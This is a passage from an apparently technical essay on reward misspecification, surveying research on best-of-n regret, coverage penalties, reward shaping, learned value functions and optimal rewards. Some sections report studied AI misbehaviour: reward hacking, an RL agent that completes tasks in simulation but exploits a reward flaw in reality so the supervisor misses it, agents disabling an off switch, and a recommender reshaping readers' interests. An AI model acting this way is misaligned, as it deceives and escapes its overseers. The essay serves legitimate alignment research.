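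They prove that no procedure for choosing among sampled responses can guarantee a regret below about ¼ · √(C · ε²), where C is the coverage of the policy it competes with. Errors on rare responses hardly affect ε², so a proxy can look accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the response an optimizer selects. In the four-answer example, ε² is only 0.169, and all of it comes from D, where the proxy is off by 13 points.

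Best-of-n can match this limit if the designer chooses n well and the starting model makes every response of the competing policy reasonably likely. It can fall short if the starting model covers those responses well only on average. A large n also provably leads to reward hacking.

Huang and colleagues' alternative is to penalize high coverage directly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's proxy return can exceed its true return by at most √(C · ε²), so a policy with low coverage can't be badly overrated. (C is one plus the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues use.) If we maximize the proxy return minus (η/2) · C, the solution is

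new probability = starting probability × max(0, proxy reward − c)/η,

where the cutoff c makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability now grows in a straight line with its score, while tilting makes it grow exponentially. The algorithm approximates this policy by accepting or rejecting samples. Drawing more samples makes the approximation more accurate but doesn't push it past the target, so performance doesn't collapse as n grows. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n eventually lost accuracy as n increased, and the new rule did not.

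We compare five methods on the four-answer proxy, each at the strength that yields the most true reward, so a badly chosen strength can't explain the differences.

| Method | Best setting | Probability of D | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest ascent | No steps | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| Tilting | λ = 1.75 | 0.021 | 1.44 |
| Best-of-n | n = 13 | 0.013 | 1.79 |
| Coverage penalty | η = 0.2 | 0.010 | 1.88 |
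| Quantilizer | q = 0.2 | 0.005 | 1.94 |

Optimizing the same proxy is useless with steepest ascent but nearly triples the true reward with a quantilizer. How the methods rank is specific to this example. With the modified proxy, whose best answer is C, all five methods converge on C at full strength and so reach the highest possible true reward of 2.

The designer also still has to choose the coverage penalty's strength. The penalty always returns D when η is below 0.001. Huang and colleagues' guarantee rules out this damage from more sampling, but not from a badly chosen η.

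Another option is soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) derive limits on the regret of both versions. The limit for ordinary best-of-n includes the proxy's largest error on any response. Softening replaces this with a milder average of the errors but adds a term for not always picking the highest-scoring response. They conclude that softening can help when the proxy is poor. In their experiment with a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline.

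The theory is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a smaller upper bound on regret doesn't prove smaller regret. For the four-answer proxy, the main term in the best-of-n bound is about 440, while the regret can't exceed 12. The bound also falls as n grows, although the actual regret rises after 13 draws. Softening helps a user who draws too many answers. With 1,000 draws, ordinary best-of-n has a mean true reward of −5.59, while a soft version with λ = 1.75 gets about 1.44. A user who could choose n = 13 would do better with ordinary best-of-n.

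Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that a penalty on the whole distribution is too conservative, because it discourages all unusual responses equally. They penalize individual responses instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Large prediction errors then indicate unfamiliar responses, and the method selects the response with the highest value of

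proxy reward − λ · prediction error.

They tested this with a small Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems, but trained the predictor only on the first. The table gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at 512 draws, both in percent.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Proxy reward and penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
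| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But on the other two sets, the best results came from ignoring the proxy reward and choosing the most familiar response, so the method seems to have worked there mainly by avoiding unfamiliar responses.

Whether Yu and colleagues changed the optimizer or the reward is also debatable, since their method could be described as a cautious way to optimize the old proxy or as ordinary best-of-n on a new one. The coverage penalty is harder to describe as a new reward, because the size of the penalty for a response depends on how likely the optimizer is to produce it, and a fixed score per response can't depend on that.

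### When something changes the agent's actions

All the methods so far try to raise the proxy return, in different ways. Some reinforcement learning algorithms differ even in what they converge to after unlimited training. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies environments where the action executed may differ from the one the agent chose, for instance because a supervisor blocks a dangerous action.

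Many algorithms learn an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards

reward + γ · Q(next state, next action).

Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimate, while Sarsa uses the next action of the agent's current policy. That action is ambiguous if a supervisor can change it, so Langlois and Everitt distinguish Virtual Sarsa, which uses the action the policy picks, from Empirical Sarsa, which uses the action actually taken. They also test an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those with higher total reward. If nothing modifies the actions, all four methods are designed to find the same optimal policies.

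In one of their environments, an agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. In either place, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the reward is −3.

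Q-learning estimates values as if the agent will be able to take its best next action. It assigns a value of 3 to reality and 1 to simulation, so the agent chooses reality and tries to exploit the flaw in both places. The supervisor catches it every time, and its average reward is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. The agent keeps doing this because the estimates never include the supervisor's intervention. An agent trained with Virtual Sarsa does the same.

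Empirical Sarsa takes the intervention into account when it plans ahead. It learns that reality leads to −3, so it chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there. The evolution strategy compares only total rewards and finds a policy that completes the task as intended in simulation but exploits the flaw in reality.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
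| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The same flawed reward produced an agent that cheats openly, one that avoids supervision and one that hides its cheating from the supervisor. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs reached the same policy after 10 million steps, so more training would probably not remove the differences between algorithms. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best choices here, even though they receive the least reward, because the supervisor can see from their behaviour that the reward is faulty.

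Ignoring interventions helps in some environments and hurts in others. In a second environment, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disable it. In a third, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drink the whisky, and the other two avoid it. Each algorithm behaves well in only one of these two environments, because it either accounts for changes to its actions in both or ignores them in both.

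Someone who considers alignment a property of the reward could reply that these algorithms effectively solve different problems. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge on a policy that would be optimal if nobody modified the agent's actions. Alignment is already relative to an environment, so they could say the same reward is being judged in two environments. But each experiment has only one real environment, and a designer can't tell which version of it the agent will be optimal for without knowing the algorithm.

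How designers record the data can also influence this. If the whisky experiment recorded the action the agent chose instead of the one that took place, Q-learning would treat drunkenness as part of the environment and learn to avoid it.

### When an outer loop selects the learner

Engineers often wrap a learning algorithm in a second one that tunes it. A commenter mentioned earlier suspected that such an outer loop could select for behaviour the inner algorithm would not learn by itself. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

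In their simplest test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present and previous choices:

| Previous choice | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by half a point but lowers the next step's by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The designer wants a short-sighted agent, so the discount factor is 0 and the agent should defect. The setup represents cases where planning ahead would be harmful. For example, a news recommender might improve its future accuracy by making its readers' interests easier to predict.

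With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward table and discount factor were the same. Each agent's own training still favoured defecting, but agents that happened to cooperate received more reward, so the outer loop copied them. Longer training without the outer loop should only have strengthened the tendency to defect, so the cooperation came from the outer loop's selection.

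A longer time horizon is only part of the explanation, because cooperation sometimes appeared even when the outer loop acted after every step. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so its present reward tends to be higher.

Q-learning could go wrong through a similar correlation without any outer loop. In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. It had learned that defecting earned −0.5 during a period when it mostly defected, and that cooperating earned 0 during a period when it mostly cooperated. Cooperating therefore looked better, although defecting would have earned more in either period.

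This reward is misaligned with the designer's wishes under the best-policy test, because its best policy over many steps is to cooperate. The problem does not show up with a short-sighted learner, but adding an outer loop to tune the learning rate can expose it without changing the reward.

The researchers found the same pattern in a simulated news recommender, which they built so that recommendations change readers' interests and drive some readers away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training was linked to larger changes in interests above about 60 percent accuracy and smaller changes below it.

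They also tried to remove the incentive by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's choices mostly benefited the next agent. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most versions of the simple test but didn't work well in the news recommender.

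## Shaping: the same ranking, different learning

Two rewards can rank every policy identically and still lead a learner to different behaviour. Designers use this in reward shaping, which adds reward to guide an agent through a task whose real reward comes late. The standard safe method is potential shaping, one of the three changes that Skalse and Abate found preserve the ranking of policies. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ(s) is a potential that the designer assigns to each state. Roughly, the agent gains reward for reaching a state with higher potential and loses it if it returns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any choice of Φ.

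### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second term subtracts the same amount. The second term adds γ²Φ(s₂), and the third subtracts it. After N steps, all that remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to zero as the run continues. The bonuses then total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

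Every policy's expected return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount. If the starting state is random, the change is the average of −Φ(s₀), which is also the same for every policy. Shaping preserves the whole ranking and the size of every gap in it. A policy that was 0.3 short of the best is still 0.3 short, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The shaped reward must therefore get the same result as the original on the best-policy test, the ranking standard and the near-optimal standard.

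Skalse and Abate prove the converse, that a change to the reward must be potential shaping if it shifts the return of every trajectory from a given starting state by the same amount. Ng and colleagues show that any other addition to the reward can make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that if an added reward preserves the optimal policies of every possible original reward in an environment, it also preserves every ranking of policies. A designer who needs to preserve only the optimal policies for all those rewards therefore has no wider choice of added rewards. One of the original rewards is zero everywhere, which makes all policies optimal. They must all remain optimal after the addition, so the added reward has to give every policy the same return, which leaves any ranking unchanged.

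### When runs end

The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) vanishes only if the run goes on forever. In a run that ends after N steps, it remains and can depend on the agent's choices. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of an agent choosing between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the current state's potential is 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. With γ = 0.9 they are 900 and 109, so the agent prefers the first state even though its original reward is lower. The same happens for any γ above about 0.1.

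The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends, so that the last step cancels all the bonuses the agent has accumulated. This applies even when the training program cuts a run off at a time limit, although the same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it. With discounting, a nonzero final potential can change how policies rank even if there is only one final state, because the leftover term depends on how long the agent takes to get there. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to reach an end eventually.

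### A corridor

A corridor has four cells and an exit to the right of cell 4. The agent starts in cell 1 and moves left or right. If it tries to move left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays in cell 1. Leaving through the exit earns 1 and ends the run, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9.

The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the highest expected return from that state. Here it is 1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2 and 0.729 in cell 1. Suppose the designer uses these values as potentials, with zero for the exit.

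| Cell | Original reward, left | Original reward, right | Shaped reward, left | Shaped reward, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.073 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.154 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.190 | 0 |

Every correct step now earns zero, and every wrong step earns a negative reward. The shaped reward subtracts V*(s) from R + γV*(s′), which equals V*(s) for the best action and is smaller for any other.

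The returns shift as the theorem predicts. Walking straight to the exit earned 0.729 and now earns 0, while standing at the wall forever earned 0 and now earns −0.729. A run that steps back once, from cell 2 to cell 1, earned 0.590 and now earns −0.139. Each return has dropped by 0.729, the potential of cell 1.

But with the original reward, an agent that looks only at the reward for its next step has no reason to prefer either direction until it reaches cell 4. If it chooses at random until then, it takes 13 steps on average to leave, or 2,451 in a corridor of 50 cells. With the shaped reward, it walks straight out in 4 steps, or 50 in the longer corridor.

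This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the agent maximizes discounted return with the same γ as in the bonus. The one-step agent effectively has a discount factor of 0, so the two rewards define different problems for it. MONA's approval of single steps can help a short-sighted agent in the same way.

Whether shaping helps depends on the potentials. Suppose the designer gets the direction wrong and assigns cells 1 to 4 potentials of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In cell 1, walking into the wall now gives a reward of −0.3 and moving right gives −1.2, so the one-step agent stays at the wall forever. This reward still ranks every policy correctly, and its distance from the original under the STARC metrics is zero.

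Shaping does change one measure from an earlier section, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a starting policy, on which Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee depends. If the starting policy moves left or right at random, and we count the time after leaving as steps with no reward, the correlation between the well-shaped reward and the original is only about 0.12. Following their guarantee would therefore mean strongly restraining optimization, even though this reward needs no restraint.

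### The learner's initial estimates

Learners that plan further ahead converge on the same policies under both rewards, but they may take much longer under one than the other. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that whether shaping helps Q-learning depends on the initial estimates of each action's value.

We can see why in cell 1 of the corridor with the well-shaped reward. After the agent tries an action, Q-learning moves its estimate for that action towards the shaped reward plus 0.9 times the best estimate for the next state.

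| Initial estimate everywhere | Left moves towards | Right moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.97 | −0.90 |
| 0 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

If the agent's estimates start at 0, a single attempt to go left is enough to show that it is worse. If they start at −1, either action looks better once the agent has tried it, so an agent that happens to try left first keeps walking into the wall until a random exploratory step takes it elsewhere. If they start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to keep trying both until their estimates fall far enough.

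Müller and Kudenko found this pattern in a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal values as potentials. With initial estimates of −1 or 1, Q-learning did not converge within 100,000 steps. With initial estimates of 0, it converged quickly, but its performance took longer to stabilize because untried actions looked as good as optimal ones. An offset of 0.01 solved this by making the untried actions look slightly worse.

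A designer can get a similar benefit by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This adds a constant b to the reward for every step that doesn't end the run, and still preserves the ranking. In a second grid experiment, with reward only at the goal, Müller and Kudenko tried several values of b for each initial estimate. Only the value that matched the estimate led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

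The shift can also harm learning by changing the reward at the end of a run. In a version of the grid that cost 1 point per step, the best shift made the potentials large and negative, so resetting the potential to zero when the program cut off a run produced a large bonus. Some agents kept returning to the cell where an earlier run had been cut off, and never learned to reach the goal in the time available. In Cart Pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a neural network learned faster than without shaping when the shift b was zero or negative, but its performance stayed close to zero when b was positive.

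These shaped rewards all rank policies identically, so they would all pass or all fail the earlier standards. A designer who approves one by those standards still doesn't know whether a particular learner will find a good policy in the time available.

### Is the help in the reward or the optimizer?

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that the designer can move the help from shaping out of the reward and into the optimizer without changing the agent's behaviour. The help may still seem to belong to the reward, because the shaped and unshaped rewards are compared using the same optimizer.

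Take two Q-learners. The first receives the shaped reward and has estimates Q(s,a). The second receives the original reward r, and its estimates start out higher by the potential of the state, so Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). After a step from s to s′, the second learner's correction is proportional to

r + γ · max Q′(s′,·) − Q′(s,a)

= r + γ · max Q(s′,·) + γΦ(s′) − Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

= [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ · max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a),

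where "max" takes the best action in the next state. The last line is the first learner's correction. If both learners have the same experience, their corrections stay equal, so their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s).

This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best or by how much. Most common methods of choosing actions depend only on these comparisons, whether the learner always takes the best action, occasionally takes a random one, or chooses better actions with higher probability. With these methods, the two learners choose each action with the same probability at every step. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and related algorithms.

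In the corridor, a learner with the shaped reward and initial estimates of 0 behaves just like one with the original reward and initial estimates of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the four cells. The designer supplies the same knowledge in both cases. Someone who evaluates the reward separately from the optimizer would count that knowledge as part of the reward in the first case and part of the optimizer in the second.

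This equivalence supports the standards that ignore shaping. If a designer can always replace shaping with different initial estimates, it makes sense to treat shaping as advice to the learner and judge the reward by the ranking that remains. But the equivalence holds only for potentials that stay fixed during learning, and it doesn't cover the one-step agent, which has no long-term estimates to adjust. Müller and Kudenko also note that choosing initial estimates can be difficult with neural networks, so shaping may be the only practical way to supply the advice.

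Wiewiora also warns, based on the equivalence, that a badly chosen potential can slow learning enormously, although it never changes which policy is best. Earlier research had found that when an agent has to reach a goal, estimates that start below the true values can make the search take time exponential in the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, estimates that start too high keep the time polynomial.

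### A bonus for riding towards the goal

A bonus that isn't based on a potential can change which policy is best. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each circle, it collected the bonus while heading towards the goal and received no penalty while heading away.

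The corridor shows how large such a bonus has to be. Suppose every step to the right earns an extra amount c, and steps to the left cost nothing. From cell 4, the agent can leave for 1 + c, or it can pace between cells 3 and 4 forever. Pacing earns c on every second step, starting with the second, which comes to

0.9c + 0.9³c + 0.9⁵c + … = 0.9c/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74c.

Pacing earns more than leaving if c is above about 0.27. At c = 0.3, an agent that starts in cell 1 earns 1.85 by walking to cell 4 and pacing, and 1.76 by leaving. The threshold falls to about 0.02 at a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and without discounting any positive bonus makes pacing better. A bonus that is harmless at one discount factor can therefore make pacing better than leaving at another.

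With potential shaping and no discounting, the bonuses around any loop add up to zero, because the agent ends at the same potential it started from. With discounting, they don't quite cancel within the loop, but the bonuses over the rest of the run make up the difference.

### Rewarding the value of a state

Designers who write a reward by hand can choose to use potentials. A reward learned from people's preferences may include bonuses that nobody intended. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study one way this happens.

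The algorithm learns from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people compare only the rewards earned in the clips. But people also care about what the behaviour will lead to after the clip ends. Someone may dislike the taste of vegetables but still choose them over ice cream for their future health.

Suppose each clip shows a single step from the same state, one leading to s′ and the other to s″. In the paper's model, a person also counts the value V of the state where the clip ends, and prefers the first clip with probability σ(V(s′) − V(s″)). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. The learning algorithm explains the same choices with σ(r̂(s′) − r̂(s″)), where r̂ is the reward it learns. With unlimited data, the two probabilities must match, so

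r̂(s′) − r̂(s″) = V(s′) − V(s″).

If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

The value function seems like a sensible thing to maximize, since it is high in states from which the agent can achieve a lot. Marklund and colleagues show how badly this can go in an environment with three states:

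- The common state has a reward of 0. If the agent chooses "move", it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise stays where it is.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal has a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step. To achieve this, the agent should always move, accepting a reward of −1 at the instrumental goal to collect M at the terminal goal. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, it spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one at each goal, so its average reward is (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12. The worst possible average is −1, from staying at the instrumental goal forever.

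In an environment that never ends, we can define a state's value as how much more total reward the agent can expect if it starts there than if it starts in the common state. The common state then has a value of 0, the terminal goal 20 − 1.12 = 18.88, and the instrumental goal 18.88 − 1 − 1.12 = 16.76. We subtract the average reward, 1.12, in both cases because each step uses up time.

An agent that maximizes these values over the long run can collect 16.76 on every step by staying at the instrumental goal. If it always moves, it averages (0 · 15 + 16.76 + 18.88)/17 = 2.10, because it spends most of its time in the common state. So it stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for every ε below 1 if M is large enough. With ε = 1/15, any M above about 1.08 is large enough.

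An agent that considers only the value of the next state follows the best policy here, which is to move from both the common state and the instrumental goal. From the common state, moving leads to an average value of 16.76/15 = 1.12, and staying leads to 0. From the instrumental goal, moving leads to 18.88 and staying to 16.76. This works because an optimal action maximizes its immediate reward plus the value of the next state, and here the immediate reward depends only on the current state. If some actions had their own penalties, this agent would ignore them and could choose badly.

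Looking just two steps ahead breaks this. At the instrumental goal, staying once and then moving earns 16.76 + 18.88 = 35.64, while moving at once earns 18.88 and then 0. The agent stays, intending to move on the next step, but then it faces the same choice and stays again.

The value function therefore fails the best-policy test as badly as any reward could, yet a short-sighted optimizer that uses it as the reward arrives at the best policy. When the same function is used as a shaping potential instead, it is safe for both kinds of agent.

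| Choice | True reward | Value of next state | True reward plus change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common state, move | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Instrumental goal, stay | −1 | 16.76 | −1 |
| Instrumental goal, move | −1 | 18.88 | 1.12 |
| Terminal goal, return | 20 | 0 | 1.12 |

In the last column, the agent gains value only when it reaches a better state, and it loses that value when it leaves. If it stays at the instrumental goal, it gains no value and still receives a penalty of 1. Over a long run the changes in value cancel, so every policy has the same average reward as under the true reward.

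This can also go wrong when the learned reward is only partly the value function. Marklund and colleagues consider mixtures of the form (1 − β) · reward + β · value and prove that the agent gets stuck even at a small β if M is large and ε is small. The agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.13 with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, or about 0.002 with M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000.

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in environments where the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often but can easily stay in some state with high value and low reward. They point to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where reaching a key requires climbing a ladder. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on a learned reward stayed at the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. If its reward counts short periods of resisting a compulsion, it might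 keep producing short periods and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would provide no further reward. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real learned rewards, so their theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

### When people judge decisions

People may instead judge how good the decisions in a clip are. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that loses less compared with the best available actions. Under this assumption, the standard algorithm learns the optimal advantage function,

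A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s),

where Q*(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This is the true reward shaped with V* as the potential, averaged over possible next states. The shaped rewards in the corridor table are an example.

The advantage function is therefore much safer to mistake for a reward than the value function is. Its highest value in each state is 0, so an agent that picks the best immediate reward acts optimally, and so does an agent that maximizes the total over any horizon. In experiments on 100 small environments, Q-learning learned faster from the advantage function than from the true reward. It still learned faster when Knox and colleagues used an approximation of the advantage function learned from 100,000 simulated preferences.

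But small errors can make the long-run agent fail while the one-step agent continues to act well. Suppose the algorithm learns the corridor's shaped rewards with 0.1 added to every entry. Moving right still has the highest immediate reward in every cell, but walking into the wall in cell 1 now gives a reward of 0.027 instead of −0.073. An agent that doesn't discount the future can collect this reward forever, so it never leaves cell 1. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal this error, because the constant adds the same amount to both clips.

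Knox and colleagues tested this by comparing the two kinds of agent in 1,080 runs on small grids. The agents performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, whether the learned reward allowed a loop with a positive total correctly predicted which agent did better. Such loops hurt the long-run agent when the best policy was to finish the task, and helped it when the best policy was to keep going. Adding clips that continue after the end of a task, with zero reward, brought the best learned value in each state closer to zero but didn't eliminate the error.

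Language model training at the time avoided this problem, perhaps by luck. According to Knox and colleagues, developers trained chatbots to maximize the learned reward of each reply separately, even in conversations with many turns. That is the right way to use an advantage function, though an odd way to use a reward that is supposed to add up over a conversation. If developers instead summed the same scores over whole conversations, a constant error in the scores could make the model prolong conversations or cut them short.

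## Judging a reward by what a given learner does with it

A designer can't use a standard based on rankings to choose which of two equivalent rewards to train on, but can use a definition that includes the learner. Under that definition, a reward is good if the particular agent trained on it earns a high true return. Hubinger set aside a similar standard for loss functions, but other researchers have built a theory on it.

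### The optimal reward problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) took the idea from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, yet animals also find eating, exploring and playing rewarding. Singh and colleagues asked which rewards would make a learning agent most successful, with success measured separately from those rewards.

Let A be an agent with a fixed learning algorithm and settings, 𝓡 the set of reward functions a designer could give it, P a distribution over environments, and F a function that scores the agent's whole life. The optimal reward for A is

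r* = argmax over r in 𝓡 of E[F(h)], where e ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), e⟩.

The agent learns from reward r in an environment e drawn from a distribution P, producing a history h. The designer averages the score F(h) over environments and histories, then picks the reward with the highest average. F serves as the true reward, and r is only a means of raising it. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls this search the optimal reward problem.

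The history includes every mistake the agent makes while learning, so a reward that leads to the best policy too slowly gets a low score. If 𝓡 contains the true reward, the optimal reward does at least as well as the true reward and may do better. If A is a perfect planner that knows its environment, only the reward's best policy matters, and the definition reduces to the best-policy test, apart from ties.

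### A forager that can't see its food

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe a limited agent that does better with a reward other than the designer's own. The agent lives in a three-by-three grid made up of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible.

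The agent always observes its own location and whether it is hungry, but it sees the worm only when they are in the same cell. It counts what has followed each action in each situation, uses these counts as a model of the world, and can plan any number of steps ahead with that model. It has no memory of where it has recently looked.

The researchers searched rewards of the form

β₁ · (1 if the agent has just eaten) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c),

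where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The designer's own reward has β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0. The best reward they found has β₁ = 0.147 and β₂ = 0.989, so most of it is a bonus for doing something the agent hasn't done lately.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran the same agent for longer and added a more capable one that tracks where the worm could be. The last column shows their per-step averages converted to totals.

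| Agent and reward | Worms in 10,000 steps | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limited agent, designer's own reward | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Limited agent, no reward (moves at random) | 60.5 | 1,200 |
| Limited agent, best reward found | 408.7 | 14,900 |
| Agent that tracks possible worm locations | – | 23,060 |

With the designer's own reward, the agent does far worse than one that moves at random. Singh and colleagues explain that its model "hallucinates" food where the agent has found food before. When the agent steps into the end of a corridor and eats a worm there, its model predicts that stepping out and back in will produce another. Each failure lowers the estimated chance, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on, but never to zero, and no other plan offers any expected reward. The new worm is in a different corridor, so the agent can pace in and out forever.

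The bonus breaks this habit by making repetition less rewarding than visiting the other corridors. Potential-based shaping couldn't do this, because the agent's plan would remain optimal under the agent's faulty model.

Sorg and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. The longest route to food requires looking 8 steps ahead. They searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth. At depth 0, the agent acts randomly whatever its reward. At intermediate depths, the best reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead would have. From depth 8 onwards, the designer's own reward was optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits never needs a reward different from the designer's.

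### Accuracy and variance

Language models raise the same problem because developers usually judge a reward model before anyone trains on it. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy alone doesn't predict how well training will go. The paper adds a second measure, reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over responses drawn from the current policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn responses, so unlike accuracy, it depends on how far apart the rewards of likely responses are.

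We can see why variance matters in a simplified policy that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response y. The probability π(y) is proportional to e raised to the logit. Policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, moves the logits in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Without a KL penalty, it changes the logit of y at a rate of

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

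where r̄ is the average reward. The squared length of the whole gradient is therefore

Σ π(y)² · (r(y) − r̄)² ≤ Σ π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)² = reward variance,

because no probability is greater than 1. If all the likely responses get nearly the same reward, the gradient is nearly zero and the policy hardly moves.

This shows only that training starts slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't then speed up quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. For language models in general, with or without a KL penalty, the time needed to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

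(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

A thousandfold reduction in variance thus makes this minimum time ten times longer, if nothing else changes. The bound also depends on the length of the responses and on how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in its parameters. That sensitivity could in theory grow during training and make up for low variance.

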